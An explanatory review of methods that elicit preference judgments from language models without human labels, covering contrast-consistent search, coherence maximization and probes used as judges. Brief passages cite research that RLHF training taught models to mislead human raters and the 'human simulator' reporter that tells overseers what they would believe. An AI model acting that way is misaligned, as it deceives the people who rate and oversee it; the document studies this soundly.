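# Eliciting preference judgments from language models by consistency, without human labels

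## What is a preference judgment elicited without labels, and why would anyone want one?

A preference judgment is a verdict that one option is better than another by some standard, for instance that one reply to a user's question is more helpful than another. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can make such judgments, and developers use the judgments to train and grade other models. Normally people supply the standard by judging thousands of examples themselves. A small group of methods uses none of these human labels. They start with a language model and a set of examples that nobody has judged, and search for judgments that are consistent with one another.

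*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which reads verdicts from a model's internal state by requiring opposite answers to a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions with a definite answer, but Wen and colleagues also tried ICM on helpfulness, where it is much less obvious that a correct answer exists.

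### Two replies about a necklace

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how raters disagree over length with two replies to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Reply A takes 356 words and works through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. Reply B takes 53 words and answers, in effect, that it depends on the person's taste.

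A base model has learned only to predict text. Given the necklace question, it may answer, or it may continue with three more questions about jewellery, as a web page might. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which means further training on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards. Before making a prediction, either kind of model converts text into long lists of numbers at each layer, called activations. CCS uses these activations, while ICM uses the probabilities the model outputs.

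There are two ordinary ways to show a model what a task is. One is to put examples in the prompt, in this case judged pairs, followed by the pair in question. Wen and colleagues fit about 160 judged pairs into the prompt when the task is comparing replies. The other is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on judged pairs and so changes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To have a base model compare two replies, Wen and colleagues write out the question and both replies, add the claim that reply A is more helpful and harmless than reply B, and let the model complete a sentence calling the claim true or false.

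Comparisons like this one drive the standard recipe for assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies. A reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score highly. In the common Bradley–Terry version of the reward model, the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between the scores:

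P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A method that labels pairs without people can replace the raters without changing the rest of the procedure.

### Where human labels run short

Raters make mistakes, and training a model on their judgments can teach it to exploit those mistakes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers. The experimenters compared how often outputs were correct with how often people thought they were correct. RLHF raised approval without a matching rise in correctness, and people accepted more wrong answers as correct.

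Raters also disagree. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers comparing two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which set the standard recipe, labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, even though they had passed a screening test and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Extra votes ought to remove disagreement caused by carelessness, but they help only somewhat. In the summary data, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

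Much of the remaining disagreement seems to reflect differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two preference datasets and found real conflict between raters on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They read samples of these conflicts and found that length, complexity, vague prompts and similar factors influenced over 75% of them. Reward models trained on such data still favoured one reply about as strongly on the contested pairs as on the agreed ones, so they score replies for everyone according to some raters' taste.

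A more basic worry is that a rater may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions on which they have no view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Other raters have a steady view but interpret the question differently, so that "helpful" means informative to one and emotionally supportive to another. In two datasets of human feedback, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that many comparisons don't have this problem because one reply is plainly better. It is concentrated in value-laden questions, where people most want good labels.

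Some tasks are also beyond the rater's skill. Wen and colleagues asked five annotators which of two blog posts a man had written. The annotators got 60% right on the test set, while a model using labels from ICM got about 80%, the same as a model that had seen the true answers. We can measure this gap because the blog task has an answer key. Advice has no such key, so if a model judged it better than the raters did, scoring the model against the raters' labels would count the difference as the model's error.

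Nobody can supply labels, even in principle, when the target is an idealized preference. This is what a person would want if better informed and after reflection. A rater can report which necklace reply she likes now, but not which one she would like after learning everything relevant about metals, gifts and the friend, because neither she nor anyone else has been in that position.

### The hope, and what it is a hope about

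The argument for doing without labels assumes that the model already has the concept being judged. Wen and colleagues write that pretrained models have learned rich representations of correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness, so post-training can merely "elicit" these concepts rather than teach them. Burns and colleagues argue that ordinary training can be expected to produce some internal representation of truth, because knowing what is true helps with many tasks.

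The reasoning also applies to helpfulness. People on the web often thank each other for good answers and complain about bad ones, so representing what people consider a good answer can help a model predict such text. The argument is weaker here, though, because people's opinion of an answer isn't quite the same as its quality.

The method also can't elicit a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun", and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance, so eliciting an idiosyncratic preference like this would still require labels.

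If a label-free method returns the verdict "A is better" on the necklace pair, the verdict could reflect the model's disposition to choose (which reply it would itself write or pick), its concept of what is better, or its prediction of what raters would approve. The three probably agree on most pairs, which makes them easy to confuse. They can differ if reply A contains a false claim, such as that silver never tarnishes, and typical raters like the detail and miss the mistake. A prediction of approval then favours A, while a concept of helpfulness that counts falsehood against a reply favours B, provided the model knows about silver. The disposition might favour either reply, since a model that has been rewarded for length could well write something like A regardless.

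Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, make a similar distinction for matters of fact. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond while people watch through a camera. Under some plans, the diamond would be gone but the camera would still show it in place. People want to train a "reporter" that answers questions using what the system has worked out. The reporter could be a direct translator, which answers with what the human should believe given the system's information, or a human simulator, which answers with what the human would believe from watching the video. The two give identical answers wherever people understand the situation, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. Where people label wrongly, the labels favour the simulator.

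Dropping the labels removes that last pressure but not the simulator, since a model that has learned from human text presumably represents human opinion too. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that label-free probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) can easily pick up the wrong opinion. When they added a character's opinion to each film review in a dataset, the probes recovered that opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. They could tell because film reviews come with reference answers. Preferences need other tests because they have no reference answers.

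### What "label-free" leaves in

"Label-free" means that the method uses no human verdicts on the examples it is judging. Human judgment can still influence it in several other ways. Lao (2026), in *Position*, writes of computer vision that "the absence of labels does not imply the absence of human supervision". In pictures of cups on the web, for example, the handles mostly point to the right because people took and chose the pictures. A system trained on them learns this pattern without labels. Text carries human judgment much more directly, because people write down that one answer is better than another, and base models learn from that writing.

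Earlier post-training adds more human supervision. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models but left one, T0, out of their averages because it had already trained on nine of the ten test datasets. For preferences, the problem is more serious in assistants. Wen and colleagues cite figures that Meta post-trained its Llama 2 chat models on nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million pieces of preference feedback. If a label-free method finds a consistent notion of "better" in such a model, it may have recovered the preferences of the people who gave that feedback. Wen and colleagues guard against this by using base models in their experiments unless they state otherwise.

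Someone also has to word the question. For one dataset, Wen and colleagues asked which reply was more "helpful and harmless", and for training an assistant they added "honest". In the blog summary *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm still needs human input, such as a task description or a constitution (a written list of principles). Farquhar and colleagues found that the feature a probe picks up depends on details of the prompt, and they saw no principled reason to prefer one prompt to another.

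Labels can also enter through the choice of settings, which is easier to overlook. A probe's accuracy varies a lot with the layer of the model it reads from. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) used the layer where CCS scored best on a set of mathematics problems, and finding that layer requires the answers. When Wen and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they reported CCS's best accuracy over all layers, which if anything favors CCS. They chose ICM's own main setting based on search speed, without using validation data.

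The last step is to decide which end of the scale means "better". The CCS training objective only requires opposite answers, so a probe that sorts pairs perfectly may still have the ends reversed. Burns and colleagues describe a way to settle this without labels in principle, but in their evaluations they score the probe both ways and keep the higher accuracy. A probe that matched the reference answers 30% of the time would therefore be reported as 70% accurate. For facts, a few questions with known answers are enough to make this one yes-or-no choice, but when the target is a preference, the reference answers are other people's preferences.

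Label-free methods still save people a great deal of judging, since a task description and one yes-or-no answer take far less work than 3 million comparisons. But Lao warns against crediting a method with properties it inherited from the pretrained model underneath. Anyone who finds that an "unsupervised" reward model agrees with human raters should ask how much of the agreement was already in the text, the post-training or the prompt.

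### Truth and preference

Burns and colleagues limit CCS to questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether cats are mammals. Exactly one of "yes" and "no" is right, so their probabilities must add up to 1. CCS can check this without being given the correct answer.

A preference obeys the same rule only after someone has fixed the standard. By any one standard, reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B, but readers with different needs may rightly use different standards. Someone who wants to learn how to choose jewellery may prefer a long reply, while someone standing in the shop with a phone in her hand may prefer a short one. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already noted that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. Consistency alone can't determine which standard to use, because labels that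 always favour the longer reply are as consistent as labels that always favour the shorter one.

Ideally, a method would signal the difference by giving middling scores where there is no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested for this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, both typically liberal and typically conservative. They measured what share of the spread in a method's scores came from the mathematics; 50% would mean that the method was just as decisive about politics. The share was under 60% for every label-free method they tried, including some that were good at the mathematics. They admit that the mixture is artificial, since few real datasets combine mathematics with political claims.

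## How does contrast-consistent search read a judgment from a model's activations?

Contrast-consistent search relies on the rule that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Burns and colleagues write each question out twice, once with each answer, and run the model on both texts. They then train a probe to find a direction in the activations that puts the two texts in each pair on opposite sides. The language model doesn't change during this training, and the probe has only one weight for each number in the activations, plus a constant.

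### Building the pairs

For the film review "I loved this movie," for example, Burns and colleagues ask whether the sentiment is positive or negative, then end one copy of the text with "positive" and the other with "negative." The two copies form a contrast pair, written x+ and x−. Because the copies are identical up to the last word, any difference in the activations at that word must come from the word itself or from how it changes the claim.

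Tasks with more than two possible answers must first be reduced to two choices. For news articles on four topics, the experimenters offered the right topic and a randomly chosen wrong one as choice 1 and choice 2, in random order. One copy of each question then ended in "choice 1" and the other in "choice 2". Writing these questions required knowing the right topic, so the experimenters used labels before the search began. More generally, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

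CCS requires only that the two answers exclude each other. A pair could also end in "reply A" and "reply B", though a probe might not then find a preference.

### Subtracting the mean of each half

The two texts in a yes-or-no pair differ in their final word, "yes" or "no", and in whether they are true. The difference in wording is a problem because a probe could separate the texts by it alone. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "yes" and 0 to every text ending in "no" would be perfectly consistent and confident, but its answer to every question would be "yes".

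To remove the effect of the wording, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same for the "no" texts, using their own average. (They also rescale the activations, but this matters less.)

An invented example shows why this works. Suppose one number in the activations is 10 when a text ends in "yes" and −10 when it ends in "no", plus 1 if the text is true and minus 1 if it is false. For "Are cats mammals?", the number is 11 for the "yes" text, which is true, and −11 for the "no" text, which is false. For "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", it is 9 for the "yes" text, which is false, and −9 for the "no" text, which is true. The average is 10 for the "yes" texts and −10 for the "no" texts. Subtracting each group's average leaves 1 for both true texts and −1 for both false texts, whichever word they end with.

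The example depends on having as many questions with the answer "yes" as with the answer "no". If every answer were "yes", the averages would be 11 and −11, and subtracting them would leave only zeros. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, which requires labels. Angsten and Hays (2023) showed in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that an unbalanced training set can make the method fail.

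The arithmetic doesn't explain every result. When Canavan and colleagues trained probes only on correct solutions to mathematics problems, the probes did much worse than with a balanced set, as expected. But they were surprised that probes trained only on incorrect solutions did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Comparisons between two replies are easier to balance, because shuffling which reply comes first makes each answer right about half the time, without anyone having to know the answers.

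Subtracting one average per half can also leave distractions behind. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) added one random word to half of their film-review prompts and a different one to the rest. If a model represents a particular combination of answer and random word as a separate feature, the subtraction doesn't remove that feature. Probes trained in the usual way on the model Mistral-7B then correctly identified the sentiment of only 53% of the reviews.

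Laurito and colleagues raised this to 77% by grouping similar pairs and subtracting the averages within each group. To form the groups, they first averaged the two activations of each pair. Since one text in every pair is true and the other false, this largely cancels the truth feature, so the grouping doesn't erase the feature the probe is meant to find. A probe with access to the labels reached 94%, so their method still missed much of the information.

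### The loss, with numbers

The probe turns an activation vector x into a probability using the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley–Terry model:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

Here θ is the list of weights and b is the constant. Write p+ for the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" text and p− for the probability that it gives to the "no" text. Training looks for weights that make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

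loss = (p+ − (1 − p−))² + min(p+, p−)²

The loss has a consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and a confidence term, which is zero when at least one of the two texts gets probability 0. Four cases show why it needs both.

| p+ | p− | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
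| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

A probe could minimize the consistency term alone by giving every text a probability of 0.5, and the confidence term alone by giving every text a probability of 0. The sum of the two terms is low only when one text in a pair gets a high probability and the other a low one.

The last row swaps the first row's two values and has the same loss. If the right answer is "yes", 0.9 and 0.2 are good readings and 0.2 and 0.9 are bad ones, but the loss can't be used to tell them apart.

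Burns and colleagues start from random weights and lower the loss by small adjustments. They repeat this ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. For a new question, the finished probe offers two estimates of the probability of "yes", namely p+ and 1 − p−. These may differ slightly, so the prediction is their average:

½ (p+ + (1 − p−))

With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the average of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2 is 0.85, which counts as "yes". With the readings reversed, the average is 0.15, which counts as "no".

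Once the probe has sorted statements into two groups, someone still has to find out which group is true and which is false. Burns and colleagues propose doing this without labels by using compound statements. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" in one group and "22 + 59 = 237" in the other. If the groups separate true from false, one of these statements is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group where the probe puts the joined statement must then be the false one. This works only if the model evaluates compound statements properly. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues in their evaluations, instead chose the assignment that agreed best with the answers.

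### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models: T5, UnifiedQA, T0, GPT-J, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Their ten datasets included film and product reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about whether one text implies another. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset, except one that had only 500, and used 60% for training and the rest for testing. They averaged results over about nine prompt wordings per dataset.

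The obvious alternative is zero-shot prompting, which means asking the question without examples and taking the answer that the model considers more probable. Models often lean towards one answer regardless of the question. To correct for this, the experimenters moved the cut-off until each answer came up half the time, which they call calibration. As a ceiling, they trained a probe of the same general kind with the correct labels. Leaving out T0, the averages were:

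| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Probe with labels | 83.7% |

CCS's accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt. Its standard deviation across wordings was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot.

CCS beat calibrated zero-shot by four points on average, but the gain varied widely across models. T5 rose from 58.8% to 71.5%, which accounts for more than half of the average gain, and GPT-J rose from 56.0% to 61.7%. DeBERTa and UnifiedQA gained about two points each, and RoBERTa lost about two. CCS helped most where asking the model directly had worked badly. It still scored more than 12 points below the probe trained with labels, so the activations contained much more information about the answers than CCS extracted.

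A probe could get good results by learning a quirk of one dataset, so Burns and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A direction found in product reviews therefore also works on quite different questions, which is the paper's best evidence that CCS finds something general.

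They also tried to show that the probe doesn't just read off the answer the model was about to give. They used a version of DeBERTa with no extra training for classification and put the word "positive" or "negative" in the middle of the text instead of at the end. The model's output at the last word then carries little information about sentiment, and a classifier based on it got 71.6% right on the Amazon reviews. CCS got 93.7% using the activations at the same place.

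### The misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues hoped that CCS would keep working when a model's output was wrong. To test this, they put a list of absurd answers before each question. According to the list, Abraham Lincoln was president in 1955 and the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. A model that imitates its context should continue with more wrong answers, even if its activations still distinguish true from false.

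Most of the models were hardly affected. The exception was UnifiedQA, whose calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% while its CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. UnifiedQA seems to represent the right answer even when it outputs the wrong one.

A footnote in the paper makes that interpretation doubtful. When the experimenters replaced the absurd answers with correct ones, the models behaved similarly. The list may have hurt UnifiedQA because it was out of place before a film review, rather than because the model imitated its errors.

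The result also depends on which activations the probe uses. UnifiedQA has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that produces the answer, and the stable figures come from the encoder. With decoder activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. So the experiment shows that some activations remain informative when the output gets worse, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test a model that is actively deceiving anyone.

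### A simpler method that does nearly as well

Much of the attention to CCS went to its loss, because the loss seemed to define truth by its logical properties. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search*, argued that most of the method's performance came from the contrast pairs. The evidence was already in the original paper, which included two methods that use the pairs without the loss.

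One of the simpler methods uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. After subtracting the means, Burns and colleagues take the difference between the two activations in each pair and find the first principal component of these differences. They then sort the pairs by which side of zero their differences fall on along that component. This method's accuracy averaged 69.2%. The other method looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, and it averaged 69.8%. Emmons notes that these are 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. Even the remaining gap might not come from the loss, since CCS can adjust the constant b while the simpler methods fix their cut-off at zero.

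The similarity has a mathematical explanation, which Emmons credits to Nora Belrose. Pick any direction, and let X and Y be the positions of the "yes" text and the "no" text along it. Subtracting the means has made X and Y average zero, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the texts lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. If true texts sit at 1 and false texts at −1, the variance is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If the two texts of a pair always sit at the same place, as they would for a feature like review length, the variance is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Searching for the largest variance therefore finds directions that also have a low CCS loss.

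Laurito and colleagues give the same derivation and conclude that, if a low loss goes with high variance, CCS will tend to find whichever difference between the two texts is most prominent in the activations. It will find truth only if no other difference between them is more prominent.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each term of the loss contributes, using Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS worked well. Without the consistency term, average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. Without the confidence term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Accuracy barely recovered when they used other means to rule out the solution that gives 0.5 to everything, so the confidence term must do more than prevent that solution.

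Schouten and Bloem's explanation is that a probe can easily be consistent along a direction in which the activations are almost constant, because every reading is close to 0.5 and any two readings add up to about 1. The confidence term steers the probe away from such directions and towards those with high variance. They argue that the two positions in each pair should cancel out while each position is large.

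The first principal component can miss this. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, the component did little better than chance on three datasets, while CCS typically scored over 90%. On a dataset about which country a city lies in, for instance, the first component got 51% right and the second got 97%. The activations contained the information, but some other difference between the texts accounted for more of the variation.

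The result of CCS can depend on the random starting weights. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments, all 30 runs reached 99% accuracy on the city dataset, but accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They therefore replace the search with an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved directly. The solution is a ranked list of directions, each with a number that measures how well the two halves of the pairs cancel out along it. The top direction matches CCS's accuracy where CCS is stable, and otherwise its accuracy mostly falls between those of CCS's best and worst runs.

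The ranking can also reveal when a dataset contains more than one contrast. In a set of questions about cause and effect, the top direction tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated guests who "were gracious" from guests who "went hungry". Schouten and Bloem discovered this by reading the examples at the extremes of the top direction, which doesn't require an answer key. The second direction picked the sensible answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS run.

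### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now run CCS mainly for comparison with other methods. Canavan and colleagues tested it alongside a prompting method in which a model labels some examples, and those labels are added to the prompt when it labels more. One task was to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, with a score of 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. When the training data had equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences, CCS could reach 0.75 on Llama 3.1 8B. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no label-free method scored above 0.75, even on a larger model.

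*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes CCS among 16 methods for detecting false or unsupported statements in generated text, and *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) lists it among the unsupervised baselines for probes that detect correct answers. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) extends CCS by keeping the standard loss and adding measures of how robust the recovered knowledge is.

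Researchers have also used CCS to check results from other probes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines whether the directions that separate factual from non-factual answers change as a conversation goes on. The experimenters ran CCS 100 times on Google's Gemma 3 model and found that its directions also changed. They based this on only 70 of the runs, using an answer key to exclude the other 30, in which the probe got less than 90% of ordinary factual questions right.

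## What happens when probes are pointed at preferences and rankings?

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turns a comparison into a contrast pair by showing a model two options, asking which is better by a named standard, and writing out the answer twice, once for each option. For the necklace replies, one text would end with "the more helpful reply is Choice 1" and the other with "the more helpful reply is Choice 2". Exactly one of these texts is true unless the replies are equally helpful, and the format has no way to express a tie.

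Subtracting the mean of each half removes the difference between the digits "1" and "2". It should also remove a constant bias towards the first reply, which is common in models used as judges. It doesn't remove a bias towards longer replies, because the longer reply is sometimes Choice 1 and sometimes Choice 2. "Is longer" therefore varies from pair to pair just as "is more helpful" does, and a probe could find either.

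### From pairs to whole rankings

People often want a ranking of many items rather than a single verdict. Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) adapted CCS to this task in *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*. They noted that a list of eight items contains 28 pairs, enough to train a probe. They tried pairwise, pointwise and listwise versions.

In the pairwise version, each prompt is a question about whether item A exceeds item B by some criterion. One copy ends with "yes" and the other with "no", and the probe is trained with the original CCS loss. The only constraint is that the two answers to a question exclude each other. The model has to read every pair, which takes a lot of compute for long lists, and the verdicts can be circular, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

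In the pointwise version, the model reads one item at a time, in a sentence such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank. The probe turns the activations at the blank into a score *s* between 0 and 1. For any two items, the loss is

loss = min( max(0, s_A − s_B + m), max(0, s_B − s_A + m) )

where *m* is a margin, set at 0.2. With scores of 0.7 and 0.6, the two terms are 0.3 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the scores are at least 0.2 apart, in either order. The added constraint is therefore that items must stand clearly apart on one scale. A variant called the triplet loss brings in a third item and requires its distances from the other two to differ by the margin. Since each item has a single score, the final order can't contain a circle.

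The listwise version fits the whole list at once. With four items, the probe gives each item four numbers between 0 and 1 that never rise from left to right, and an item at rank 3 should get 1, 1, 1, 0. The loss pushes every number towards 0 or 1. It also pushes the four items' first numbers to add up to 4, their second numbers to 3, their third to 2 and their fourth to 1. Both conditions are met only when there is exactly one item at each rank.

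Stoehr and colleagues compared these probes with prompting on six collections of ranking tasks. Half of them required knowledge of the world, such as the sizes of countries, and half supplied the information in the prompt. Probing beat prompting with DeBERTa and GPT-2, which have 100 and 124 million parameters, and did about as well or slightly better with the 7-billion-parameter MPT-7B. The triplet loss gave the best results on average. In the main experiments, each probe trained on the list it then ranked. In a further test, probes worked on lists they hadn't trained on and came fairly close to the performance of probes trained with labels.

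None of these tasks required a preference from the model. Most of the lists consisted of product reviews to rank by how favourable they were, and for these the model only had to recognize the opinion each reviewer had written. The experiments show that consistency can recover an order, but they provide little evidence about preferences.

### Probes as judges

Maiya and colleagues applied probes to the kind of judging that developers give to language models. They used 15 models from four families (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral), with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters. They used the simpler principal-component method instead of the CCS loss, and applied it to the last layer's activations at the final digit. Their supervised probe uses labels to fit a logistic regression to the difference between the two activations in each pair.

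The baseline was prompting. The model answered each question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and the experimenters averaged the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". A probe also needs two passes through the model, so the two methods use about the same amount of compute.

The first experiment used MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, with the human judges' majority vote as the reference. On Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models, supervised and unsupervised probes both reached an F1 of about 0.8, better than prompting. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms.) The human judges agreed with one another 80% of the time.

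Three of the next six datasets contained people's ratings of news summaries and short stories for qualities such as coherence, empathy and surprise. The experimenters converted these ratings into comparisons. The other three datasets tested common sense, for instance by asking which of two endings fits a story. Unsupervised probes beat prompting in all but one test case, which involved the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A probe on a small model almost always beat prompting with a much larger model from the same family.

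Supervised probes, trained on 5,000 labelled examples, did better still. The improvement was larger for text quality than for common sense. Maiya and colleagues suggest this is because text quality is more subjective, so labels help the probe match the tastes of a particular group of raters.

The gap between probing and prompting may also depend on how well the model answers directly. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes with 500 labels. On Nectar, a dataset of compared replies, the small model Qwen 3 0.6B got 49.8% right when asked directly, while a probe on its activations got 75.3%. But the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 got 89.9% by answering directly. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, direct answers stayed near chance at every size, and probes reached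 57% to 62%.

### What the direction stands for

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their probes had learned something general by training a probe on each of the six datasets, using Llama 3.1 70B, and testing it on the other five. The choice of training dataset hardly affected the unsupervised probes, which all scored 0.77 on one set of news summaries and 0.98 or 0.99 on story endings. It affected supervised probes much more. One trained on summaries scored only 0.78 on the story endings.

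If one direction picks out both sensible endings and coherent summaries, it seems to mark whether the answer just given fits the question, and probably doesn't represent coherence or any other particular standard. The prompt then supplies the standard, so a probe that labels replies for helpfulness relies on the model's interpretation of "more helpful".

It is less clear whether the model uses this direction when it judges. Maiya and colleagues removed the direction from the last token's activations at every layer and prompted the models as usual on MT-Bench. F1 rose by at most 0.03 and fell by at most 0.01. They suggest that several directions may carry the same information, so removing one makes little difference. Alternatively, the probe may detect how the model assesses an answer already on the page, which may differ from how it chooses one. This second explanation is at least plausible,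 because the activations come from the digit itself, after the choice.

### Comparisons designed to mislead

LLMBar is a benchmark in which judges decide which of two answers follows an instruction better. In its adversarial subsets, the worse answer looks better on the surface. Maiya and colleagues trained their probes on the ordinary subsets and tested them on the adversarial ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probes and prompting all did worse on the adversarial subsets, but the probes' performance fell much less on all but one of them. Results on four smaller models were broadly similar.

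Mukherjee and Sitaram (*Opening LLM Judges*, 2026) ran a larger test with 50 models and supervised probes. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the models' own verdicts, averaged over both orders, agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time. Probes on the same models agreed with them 84.6% of the time.

That figure overstates what the probes found. Always choosing the shorter answer is correct 79.9% of the time on this set, and the probes were trained on its labels, so they could have learned this rule. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, accuracy fell to 68.6%, erasing nearly half of the probes' lead over chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 50.7%, so a real signal remained.

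Maiya and colleagues corrected for the order of the answers but not for their length. Their LLMBar test still offers some protection, because the probes were trained without adversarial labels. A probe that had learned to favour the more polished answer in the ordinary subsets would have done badly on the adversarial ones.

Elsewhere, reading the activations helped less. On MT-Bench, the probes in Mukherjee and Sitaram's study scored 75.6%, against 69.7% for the averaged verdicts. On HH-RLHF they scored 55.5%, slightly worse than the verdicts at 58.2%, and on JudgeBench the two were nearly equal. Across eight benchmarks, the probes gained most over the models' single-order verdicts where length alone predicted the human label (a rank correlation of 0.90). So a probe seems most useful when the activations contain information about what people preferred but a surface feature sways the model's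 answer. It can't help much when the activations contain little of that information.

### Which end is "better"?

Like CCS, the principal-component method does not determine which end of a direction means "better". Maiya and colleagues found that the unsupervised probes from their six datasets were highly similar "up to sign", meaning that some pointed in the opposite direction to others. They give no rule for choosing between the two directions.

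Stoehr and colleagues treat the order A, B, C as equivalent to C, B, A when scoring, and reverse a predicted order if that improves its score. Accuracy therefore can't drop below 50%, and random orders of short lists can score well above that. If the direction is chosen separately for each list, a random order of five items gets 66% of its pairs right on average. Prompting seems to have been scored the same way, so the comparison between methods may still be fair, but the absolute scores are inflated.

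A probe's sign matters far more when the probe supplies training labels than when it is used for evaluation. A reward model trained on reversed labels would steer an assistant towards the worse reply in exactly the pairs that the probe had sorted correctly apart from the sign.

The transfer results suggest a way to choose the direction's sign without asking anyone for a preference. If the direction that works for story endings also works for summaries, a developer could set its sign using common-sense questions, where the answers aren't in dispute, and then apply it to helpfulness. This would work only if the sign transfers along with the direction, which would need separate testing.

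### Why did CCS fail on Alpaca?

Wen and colleagues got a very different result when they tried CCS as a baseline for ICM. On preference data from Alpaca, a set of user requests with two replies each, CCS reached 53.0%, even though they had used the correct answers to pick both the best layer and the better of the two directions. CCS did better on their factual tasks, with 67.0% on mathematics solutions and 63.0% on common misconceptions.

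Even the probe's score of 53.0% may overstate its accuracy, and it is hard to distinguish from chance. On the 933 test pairs, random guessing would score 51.3% on average after keeping the better-scoring direction, and choosing the best of many layers would raise this further.

| | Maiya and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | First principal component | CCS loss |
| Layer | Last | Best, chosen with the answers |
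| Texts end in | "1" or "2" | "True" or "False" |
| Comparisons | MT-Bench | Alpaca |
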